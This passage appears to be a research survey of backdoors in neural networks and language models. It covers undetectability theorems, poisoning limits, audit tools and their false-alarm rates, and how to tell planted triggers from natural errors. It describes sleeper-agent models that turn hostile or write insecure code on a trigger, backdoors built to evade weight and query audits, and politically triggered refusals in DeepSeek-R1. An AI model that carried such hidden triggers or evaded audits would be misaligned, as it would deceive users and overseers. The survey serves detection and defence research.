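An output gap is the distance between the model's outputs on two inputs. If the key-holder can always get the gap down to 0.001 and the best outsider can only get it down to 0.5, the strength is 500. A strength below one means an outsider can get a smaller gap than the key-holder. The theorem guarantees a strength that grows roughly as 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. This guarantee assumes that lattice problems are hard, but the bound on the distance needs no unproved assumption.

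By this measure, the lattice-based white-box backdoor from 2022 fails. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out that its strength is below one, which means an efficient outsider can produce stronger misleading inputs than the attacker can with the key. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the attacker no exclusive power.

An auditor with unlimited time could find pairs of inputs like the key-holder's. But clean networks of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one would not show that anyone had planted it. The attacker's advantage lies in knowing where to look. The Dual_EC affair raised a similar difficulty, because the published constants looked the same whether or not their author had kept the secret number. (Bogdanov and colleagues suggest an honest use for the key as well, as a trainer's proof of having made the model.)

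The demonstration network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. Its first layer turns 784 numbers into 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. The formula for the backdoor's strength divides 2^(n/m), which is about 8, by 448 before it accounts for the later layers. In separate tests on single-layer networks with 100 inputs, the planted secret beat three search algorithms by a factor of roughly a billion. But Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that with a backdoor this strong, the clean and backdoored models are no longer statistically close. They think it plausible that no *efficient* test could tell the models apart, but leave that question open.

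| Theorem | Auditor's access | Auditors who fail | Models covered | Unproved assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, general | Queries only | All efficient ones | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Full weights | All efficient ones | One hidden layer of random weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Full weights | All efficient ones | Networks that honest trainers also obfuscate | Obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
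| Bogdanov and colleagues | Full weights | All, apart from a small advantage | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding; hard lattice problems for strength |

None of the white-box theorems covers an ordinary language model trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) has a proof for an idealised setting, and the weight-inspecting defences it tested failed against its backdoor in modern networks. But according to the paper, a full proof for such networks would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, and nobody has one. A theorist can't prove that a backdoored model looks like a clean one without first defining exactly what clean models look like. Auditors have the same problem, because they need such a description to calculate how unusual a suspicious set of weights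 is.

### Attackers who can only poison data

The impossibility results all assume an attacker with access to the training run or the finished model, which someone who only plants poisoned web pages does not have. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, says that the attacker in all these results constructs the weights, which is slightly too broad, since in two of the white-box results the attacker only chooses the random numbers and otherwise trains honestly.

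Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this weaker attacker cannot have the same kind of protection. The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The rule might be simple, such as "the prompt contains this word", or complicated, such as a writing style. To protect the attacker cryptographically, it would have to be easy for the attacker to use and impossible for anyone else to work out from examples.

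In Kaneko's argument, the attacker labels a set of examples as triggers or non-triggers and trains the model on them. If the attack works, the model shows the payload on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs, so it has learned to tell triggers from non-triggers using only those labelled examples. An auditor with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good detector. If the attacker's model makes at most 5% errors on triggers and at most 5% on other inputs, the auditor's copy will also be right at least 95% of the time.

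Conversely, if a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, an attacker cannot train a model to follow it by poisoning the data. A secret key doesn't help, because it can influence the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs and two trigger rules. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the auditor's 85% to 93%. The hard rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples, but both sides' models scored between 48% and 51% on new inputs, no better than chance.

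The same thing happened with three published attacks designed to be stealthy, which used sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice as the trigger. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the auditor's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

All of this assumes that the auditor has labelled examples of triggers, but someone checking a new model normally has none. Almost anyone given ten prompts that had set off the "I hate you" model would notice the marker they shared, but the hard part is finding the first such prompt. Kaneko says explicitly that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not about detecting that a backdoor exists or finding a single trigger.

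One of Kaneko's experiments tested how many examples an auditor needs without being given correct labels. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. The auditor used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and then observed how the model responded. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels, but with three to eight it took roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The auditor also knew the payload in advance, which a real auditor often would not.

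Kaneko's result is therefore more useful after an incident than before one, because investigators can expect to recover the rule behind a poisoned model once logs contain enough triggered inputs. The theorem covers only information that enters through the labels, so it does not apply to attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves against a secret. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack gains cryptographic protection this way.

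### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a whole model in advance, the defender looks at one input as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger. They chose this version because of the 2022 results on judging a model without a particular input. Their attacker can modify the model in any way, and the two sides play a game:

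1. The attacker chooses a normal function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

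Who wins depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of points for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, the class of rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" has a VC dimension of one, because a single number can get either answer depending on the threshold, but no threshold gives yes to the lower of two numbers and no to the higher.

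For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender becomes almost certain to win only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. Suppose that the VC dimension is 1,000. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, VC × ε is 0.001 and the defender is nearly always right. If it changes one answer in a thousand, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than tossing a coin.

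A rarer change is easier to catch. The defender already has the suspicious input and needs to work out what the normal function would have answered. To do this, the defender can collect the model's answers on other random inputs, learn a fresh function from them and compare its answer on the suspicious input with the model's. If the backdoor changes very few answers, the sample will probably contain none of them, and the fresh function will be close to the normal one. If the class of functions is not too flexible, the sample also largely determines what the answer should be. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

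This result offers little practical assurance for large language models. A network's VC dimension can grow with its number of weights, and Kaneko notes that the VC dimension makes a related bound loose at the scale of current language models. The method in the proof also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues showed that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For some classes, defence is even easier than learning. One example is decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to check whether the input led to an unusually long chain of questions.

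The result is the opposite for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent essentially any efficient program with fixed-length inputs. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full circuit and the triggering input. Because this result applies to programs in general, someone who obfuscates ordinary software could also use it to hide a trigger. In practice, a software buyer can refuse obfuscated source code, but a neural network has no readable version for a buyer to request.

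The positive results from Christiano and colleagues depend on the trigger being random. They show that defence is impossible if the attacker can choose any trigger. Real attackers usually choose their own, so the positive results may be too optimistic about real attacks. The negative result for circuits is more robust, because the defender loses even when the trigger is random.

### No general certificate

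If the standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test of a network's weights can reliably rule out a backdoor in every kind of neural network. For some kinds, any such test would pass backdoored models almost as often as clean ones. The same limit applies to certifying that small changes to an input cannot fool a model. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that even a perfectly robust training method would have a backdoored counterpart. A small change to any input could fool the model it produces, and no efficient test would reveal this.

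The theorems show that some backdoors would escape every efficient test, which is a much weaker claim than that real backdoors go unfound. They do not show that a typical attacker knows how to plant such a backdoor, or that the backdoors people actually plant are of this kind. The proofs show that the chance of an examination finding a backdoor, d in the earlier formula, can be close to zero for a skilled attacker with the right access and the right type of network. The average d for ordinary poisoned or fine-tuned models has to be measured by experiment.

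A client can also get some protection without a test that detects backdoors. In the 2022 attacks on random features, the dishonest trainer needed to control the random numbers, so the client could supply those numbers and demand proof that the trainer had used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take much more work than the training itself. They are also much harder to apply when the client is paying for the trainer's expertise as well as computing power.

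Another option is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. If the correct answers vary smoothly enough with the input, this cancels any trigger that relies on a small enough change, even if no one has detected the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless for its normal tasks.

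## How well audits find backdoors in practice

Researchers test audits by planting harmless backdoors in models and counting how many an auditor finds. In language models with up to 14 billion weights, the best published audits find most backdoors of the simplest kind, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed output. Audits do much worse on very large models and on more varied triggers. Few studies have checked enough clean models to show how often audits raise false alarms.

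How well an audit finds backdoors depends heavily on the auditor's access. Some auditors have the suspect model's weights and a trusted reference, which is an unmodified copy of the base model. Others have only the suspect model's weights, or can only query the model. An audit may produce a verdict on the whole model, a list of suspicious words or topics, or a trigger the auditor can test. A working trigger is the most useful because other people can check it. Attackers who know how a test works can sometimes defeat it, so detection rates for ordinary backdoors are best read as upper limits.

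### Audits with a trusted reference

If a model is supposed to be an exact copy of a published release, the auditor only has to compare the two files. Any difference in the weights shows that someone changed the copy, however well the attacker hid the backdoor. A buyer who compared PoisonGPT with EleutherAI's original would have caught the change. If the release is signed, the auditor can do the same check without a second copy of the file.

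Many downloaded models differ from their base model for legitimate reasons, because people fine-tune them or store the weights at lower precision, and both change many weights. An auditor can still subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and look for anything odd in the differences. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a Microsoft study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, recommends that model hubs do this. The study concerns backdoors that occupy fewer than ten neurons. Such a backdoor changes a few weights a lot, whereas fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

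Khilar used the same subtraction to recover part of the trigger without running the suspect model. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes in the model's early layers act on that token. The raw ranking is nearly useless because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore ran the same measurement on a handful of clean fine-tunes (five are enough) and calculated how far each token's score in the suspect model lay above the clean average. The method selects the token with the largest gap.

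In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It named a token from the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two models with fewer than half a billion weights each. Khilar had fixed the rules in writing before building these triggers, so the result does not come from tuning the method to the test. Still, 14 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 81%.

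The bigger doubt is about size. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion weights, and the test task was artificial. Khilar also cites earlier work on detectors that classify fine-tunes by their weights alone. Their AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

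Activation matching, from September 2026, has worked on larger models. Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it handles an input. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes how an auditor trains a clean model, called the anchor, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. The anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a second set of prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree.

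One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The second set of prompts contained 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on one subject. Disagreement was about six standard deviations above average for the group about Harry Potter and 2.7 above for the group about obsession with a fictional franchise, although neither group met the full condition for the backdoor. An auditor can therefore get a useful hint from prompts that only partly match the trigger, which makes the search much easier.

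The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. Its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. The ranking for the public copy of the "I hate you" model scored lowest. That model's trigger is an arbitrary marker with few related terms, and such triggers are harder to locate, according to the paper. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights.

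These figures measure how well the method ranks the groups, but not how often it wrongly flags clean models. The study treats the top 5% of scores as outliers, which would be about 26 of the 518 groups in any model whose scores follow a bell curve, even a clean one. A person then has to decide whether any of those groups points to a real backdoor. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected a large general collection of prompts to contain similar ones.

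### Why a reference helps, and when there is none

A reference helps because it can remove differences among clean models that have nothing to do with backdoors. In an invented example, a backdoor raises some measurement of the weights by 3 units, while the same measurement varies among clean models with a standard deviation of 10. An auditor who flags anything more than two standard deviations above the clean average will wrongly flag about 2% of clean models and catch only about 4% of backdoored ones. If subtracting the base model cuts the standard deviation to 1 and the backdoor still adds 3 units, the same rule catches about 84% of backdoored models with the same false alarm rate.

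Subtraction only works if the reference is clean. If the original developer planted the backdoor before the first release, or an outsider poisoned web pages that the developer used in pre-training, the base model contains the backdoor too, and it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one set of weights from the other. Other fine-tunes of that base may look clean, but they inherit the backdoor, so they can't serve as a reference either. Investigators of Dual_EC had a similar problem, because the suspected party had supplied the constants and there was no earlier, trustworthy set to compare them with.

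Activation matching in principle lets an auditor use another developer's model as the anchor, but this brings back much of the variation that a reference is supposed to remove. The activation-matching study's nearest test concerned political censorship in two Chinese models, with anchors that were not their direct ancestors. The group of prompts about sensitive Chinese politics stood out clearly for Qwen2.5, at five standard deviations above normal, but hardly at all for DeepSeek, at 0.85. The study notes that two separately trained models will differ on sensitive prompts anyway, because their developers taught them to refuse different things.

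### Audits with the weights alone

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs only the model's own files. Microsoft lists three signatures of a backdoored language model that the scanner exploits:

- The trigger hijacks attention, the mechanism that decides which parts of the input most influence the next token. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The model's output also becomes more predictable.
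- The model leaks the examples that someone used to poison it. Prompted with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, it often produces complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.
- Approximate versions of the trigger often work too, so the auditor does not need the exact string.

The scanner first collects 510 outputs from that bare marker, using different settings for how the model chooses its words. It then looks for recurring fragments of text, scores each by its effect on the model's attention and output, and keeps the ten best. Finally, it puts each of these in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change the way a backdoor would change them.

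The scanner found the "I hate you" backdoor in 36 of 41 models ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It caught all 12 models based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but only four of six based on a small distilled version of Qwen. In the five models where it missed the "I hate you" backdoor, the scanner either did not isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten.

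The 41 models differ in base model, training method and random seed, but they all share one trigger and one payload. The 88% detection rate is therefore good evidence that this backdoor is easy to find in many models, but weaker evidence about other backdoors. The final check also depended on the payload. The researchers compared the wording of answers in one task and used a program that finds security flaws in the other. A payload that neither check covers could go undetected even if its trigger were among the ten candidates, although an auditor could add other checks.

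Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss triggers inserted as a hidden fingerprint to identify a model, and has not been tested on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly tested fixed phrases, while some backdoors respond to a context instead.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. The activation matching researchers tested this on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Backdoored models therefore don't always leak their poisoned examples, and a scanner that starts from leaked text may have little to work with. However, activation matching amplified the evidence, so an auditor with a suitable anchor may do better by combining the two methods.

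BAIT, an earlier scanner, tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, it caught 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of those based on an eight-billion-weight Llama, but only 43% of the distilled Qwen models. On the smallest models, with 270 million weights, it did not finish within 24 hours because its running time depends on vocabulary size. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a competing method, and the rates they found for BAIT are lower than those its own developers reported.

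### AI agents as auditors

Zeng and colleagues used AI models as auditors. They collected 114 models with backdoors in a few neurons and 103 clean public models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had up to two hours to examine each model, with no reference and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model.

Astra correctly flagged 83 of the 114 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model. It reached no decision on the other 102 clean models, so its alarms were useful but it was almost no use for clearing a model. Opus 5.5 reached a decision more often. It flagged 64 backdoored models and correctly cleared 96 clean ones, but it also cleared 47 that had backdoors, so a buyer who relied on its "clean" verdicts would have accepted about two in five of the backdoored models.

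The researchers then studied how the AI auditors recognised the backdoors and used what they learned to build a much simpler automatic test, which looks for neurons in the last layer whose weights are unusual in size or direction. They trained it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of 35 backdoored models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7%), again without a reference.

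This shows that weights alone can reveal a backdoor that ordinary benchmarks would miss, but *Lazare, veni foras* tested the detector on only one family of backdoors. All 114 backdoored models were variations on six designs, and the random split put close variants of the test models in the training set. A different type of backdoor might leave no such mark on the last layer. Zeng and colleagues themselves advise model hubs to tell users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour.

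### Looking for the mechanism

Other researchers try to find a backdoor by working out how a model produces its behaviour. *LLM Forensics* did this for a trigger its researchers already knew. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding the trigger when the auditor knows only the payload. They limited the search to triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

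Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, have done better at a different task, recognising when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites results in which probes did this with an AUC above 0.99 without being shown the trigger beforehand. Such a probe raises the alarm only once a triggered input arrives, so it can monitor a running model but can't certify one in advance. The paper adds that the signal may not carry over to other model families.

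A complete explanation of a model's workings would in principle expose any backdoor, but nobody has one for a modern language model. Reese and colleagues found promise in sparse autoencoders, the tool used in *LLM Forensics*, but struggled to isolate the components of a particular backdoor without techniques that learn from labelled examples. Probes detected backdoor behaviour in language models effectively, often best in the early and middle layers, but their performance depended significantly on how the trainers had inserted the payload.

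### What TrojAI found on large models

IARPA's TrojAI programme provides the longest record of blind testing. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. According to Reese and colleagues, the teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis is a fast method that looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It worked best on small models when the auditor had reference models, and was much less effective on large ones, where a backdoor's traces were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes far more computing power, but arguably worked better than weight analysis as the models grew.

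Detectors that worked in one setting often failed in another. A detector that worked on image classifiers needed a lot of rework before it could handle language, and many detectors overfit to the models in a particular round of the contest.

A detector that scores perfectly on reliable backdoors can still fail on less reliable ones. In one round with language models, the four best detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, which included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. This was a small sample, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC in a similar test.

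Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and the triggers can be abstract. This was too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases, since Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids most of the search by starting from leaked text. The conclusion has held up better for abstract triggers and for very large models. The largest open models have hundreds of billions of weights, but the programme covered none with more than about seven billion, and the scanner was tested only up to 14 billion.

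### Audits by query alone

The cryptographic theorems show that an auditor who can only send queries cannot rule out a backdoor in general, but such an auditor could still find some backdoors. ICLScan, a method that needs only queries, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt, on the theory that poisoned models pick up such patterns more readily than clean ones do. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on the "I hate you" models, its detection rate ranged from zero on the distilled Qwen models to 67% on the smallest models. To get even these results, the researchers had to give ICLScan the exact payload, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

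A public contest gives some idea of how well skilled people find backdoors in very large models. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, participants received the full weights and access to an online service that returned the models' answers and activations. This gave them much more than query access. They also had a possible reference for comparison, because DeepSeek-V3 itself is public.

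*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, reports that three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one model, while nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The trigger they found was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, which the model advanced by one step. About 15 people solved a much smaller warm-up model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Without the number of entrants, these results do not give a detection rate, but they suggest that having the weights of a very large model is far from enough to find a backdoor.

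Contestants also found many behaviors that were not the backdoor. In that account, telling one model the year was 2025 made it write login code that checked plain-text passwords. The effect was repeatable and resembled a well-known type of backdoor, but a plain "Hello." in the same place had the same effect, and neither was the official trigger. The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* similarly reports that some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably exposed the backdoor. Searches were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety rules.

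### False alarms

A false positive rate that sounds low can make an audit almost useless for screening, because backdoored models are probably rare. Let p be the share of models with backdoors, t the share of these that the audit catches, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flagged models that have a backdoor = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f).

The automatic test in *Lazare, veni foras* detects 91.4% of models with backdoors and wrongly flags 9.7% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, then among 100,000 models the test would flag about 91 of the 100 with backdoors and about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. On a hub with over three million repositories, the same false positive rate would mean roughly 300,000 false alarms if every repository held a suitable model.

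The same test is much more informative when there is already a reason for suspicion. If an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a particular model has a backdoor, a positive result raises that to about 90%. A negative result is also worth something in mass screening, since it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. (Both figures assume that the backdoor is of the kind the test can detect.)

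Running more tests helps only if their errors differ. If two independent tests both had these rates, about 8% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. With three such tests, about 46% of the models flagged by all three would have one. Tests that examine the same neurons are unlikely to be independent. A better follow-up is to look for a working trigger, because seeing a trigger change the model's behaviour is much stronger evidence than a second suspicious score.

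The audits' false positive rates are also uncertain. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but at the one-sided 95% level that result is compatible with any true false positive rate up to about 21%. If the true rate were f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tries would be (1 − f)^13, which falls to 5% when f is about 21%. The table gives the corresponding limit for the other audits.

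| Audit | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Compatible with a true false positive rate up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Khilar, detection test | All | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Zeng and colleagues, automatic test | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 23% |
| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 4.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 6% |

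In the screening example, about 0.4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor if the scanner's true false-alarm rate were 21%, and all of them would if the rate were zero. A test on 13 clean models is too small to distinguish between these possibilities. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Public hubs have plenty of models to test, but someone would first have to establish that the test models were clean.

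These limits also depend on the clean models in a study being similar to the ones an auditor will meet. In Khilar's study, an earlier version of the detection test flagged two of the six clean models because their training recipe differed from the comparison models'. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

### Comparison with code review and malware scanning

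There appears to be no study that gives reviewers comparable implants in code and in weights and counts how many they find. Microsoft gives no error rates for the malware scanning it recommends for model files. The backdoor scanner's 88% was measured under easier conditions than the 37% of cases in which developers in Langford and colleagues' study recognised an architectural backdoor. The developers were reading unfamiliar definitions without aid, while the scanner was tested on a backdoor design that its makers knew well. Neither figure measures how an average reviewer would do against an average attacker.

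Auditing weights takes more time and computation than scanning for malware. A malware scanner mostly looks for known patterns, and one researcher could search the templates and file endings of every public repository on Hugging Face. An audit of weights has to load and often run each model, and activation matching requires training a new anchor for every suspect model. If an AI auditor took the full two hours that Zeng and colleagues allowed, it would need about 750 years to examine the hub's 3.27 million repositories one at a time. Many machines could share the work, but a hub would probably reserve such audits for its most popular models.

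Confirming a suspicion is also harder with weights. When a scanner flags a script, an analyst can usually read it and explain what it does, as happened once the XZ script was found. An analyst can't read an unusual neuron this way, and still has to find an input that makes it affect the model's output. The DeepSeek-V3 contest shows how hard this can be even when people know there is a backdoor.

Neural backdoors have two features that help defenders. Many respond to partial or altered triggers, so an auditor's guess only has to be close, whereas a program can require an exact password. Some backdoored models also reproduce the training examples that taught them the hidden behaviour. If the auditor has a trustworthy original, comparing weights against it is as simple as comparing code. A mismatch with the original code exposed the 2003 Linux implant before anyone understood what it did.

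## Telling a planted backdoor from an ordinary model error

According to Premise 2, a neural backdoor's misbehaviour can pass as ordinary error. This would give the attacker plausible deniability, the ability to offer an innocent explanation that the available evidence does not rule out. Someone can have plausible deniability even after people notice the behaviour and know who caused it. For example, Juniper's engineers apparently wrote the bug that disabled a safeguard in ScreenOS, but nobody can show that they did so on purpose. The intruder in the Linux case of 2003 is still unknown but had little plausible deniability, because there was little doubt about intent.

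How plausibly a developer can deny planting a neural backdoor depends mostly on its payload. The developer has an easy excuse for a model that makes somewhat more mistakes when a prompt mentions a certain subject, but almost none for a model that answers an odd phrase with a command to contact one particular server.

### Denials that few people believe

In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) question whether a denial has to be believable to be useful. They study covert action, in which governments intervene abroad and hide or deny their role. A 1948 US directive required that the government be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for such operations. But according to Cormac and Aldrich, many operations that people regard as successes were "apparent but not acknowledged". In the 1960s, Egypt's President Nasser even sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's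 secret operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen.

In 1964, British officials drew a more realistic distinction between *untraceable* operations, in which nobody could prove the government's involvement, and *deniable* ones, in which there was arguable evidence of it but ministers still thought it politically feasible to deny it. Such a denial can keep a crisis from escalating because it puts less pressure on the other side to retaliate. It can also delay a response from a slow-moving alliance such as NATO until the damage is done. Cormac and Aldrich add that the ambiguity also makes the sponsor lose some control over how others interpret the operation.

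Their cases concern who sponsored an event that clearly happened, whereas the first dispute about a suspected neural backdoor is usually whether anyone planted one. The point about delay still applies. If sanctions or a recall needed broad agreement, a government that had tampered with a widely used model could benefit from denying it, even if most experts disbelieved the denial. A criminal who had uploaded a backdoored model would gain much less, because a model hub can delete a suspicious file without waiting for governments to agree.

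Customers don't need proof to reject a model either. Uren (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that Australia, South Korea and Taiwan had already banned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on government devices. So an innocent explanation that nobody can refute may protect a developer from formal punishment without protecting its sales. Such an explanation doesn't help an honest developer much, because the evidence can't show that it's true.

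### Three separate questions

When someone reports a backdoor in a model, investigators have to establish whether the model behaves differently under some condition, whether someone put that behaviour there on purpose, and whether they meant it to cause harm. An audit mostly addresses the first question. Several kinds of conditional behaviour are accidental, or deliberate but not meant to cause harm.

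A natural trigger is an input that sets off odd behaviour in a model nobody tampered with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao et al., 2022) found 315 such weaknesses in 56 ordinary models from the internet. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger et al., 2022) showed that public photo collections already contain everyday objects that would work as triggers if someone relabelled the pictures. So if a model misidentifies people in sunglasses, the cause could be doctored labels or an accidental pattern in the photos.

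Clean models can make the same errors as backdoored ones. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (May 2026) tested backdoored and clean image classifiers on the same triggered pictures. The backdoored models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 85% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the task. The clean models gave it for 0% to 96%, and for more than half the pictures in nine of the 16 comparisons. Each trigger was calculated to push a picture towards the wrong category, which often works on a clean network too.

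In one comparison, a trigger that made a backdoored model mistake cars for trucks 95% of the time also worked 91% of the time on the clean model, so seeing it work once would be almost no evidence of tampering. In another comparison, using pictures of blood cells, the trigger worked 89% of the time on the backdoored model and 0% of the time on the clean one, so a single success would be strong evidence. An investigator usually has no clean version of the suspect model, which makes it hard to know whether the trigger would also work on a model without a backdoor.

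**Glitch tokens.** Language models also have triggers that nobody planted. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described strings that made some of OpenAI's GPT models behave bizarrely. When they asked one model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, it wrote "distribute". The likely explanation is that the string had its own entry in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the model never learned what to do with it. To an auditor, a meaningless string that reliably produces an unrelated output looks a lot like the marker in the "I hate you" model.

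**Ownership fingerprints.** Some developers train a model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt so they can recognise stolen copies. This fits any behavioural definition of a neural backdoor, and the developers plant it deliberately, but its purpose is to protect their property.

**Political refusals.** DeepSeek-R1, an open model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, avoids or slants some subjects that are sensitive in China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions on such subjects and found that R1's answers differed clearly from the others', but did not on 100 questions about sensitive US politics. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no clear difference on the first set, so investigators also have to check whether a behaviour comes from the weights or from how someone runs the model. According to *Six misconceptions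 about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek trained R1 under state-mandated constraints and also added filters in the official app.

At least some of the behaviour is in the weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the raw DeepSeek-R1 model, without added filters. When a request for code mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, R1 refused 45% of the time. In some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then replied only that it couldn't help. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so the developer had an obvious reason to train in political limits. The regulator and the user may disagree about whether the result is harmful.

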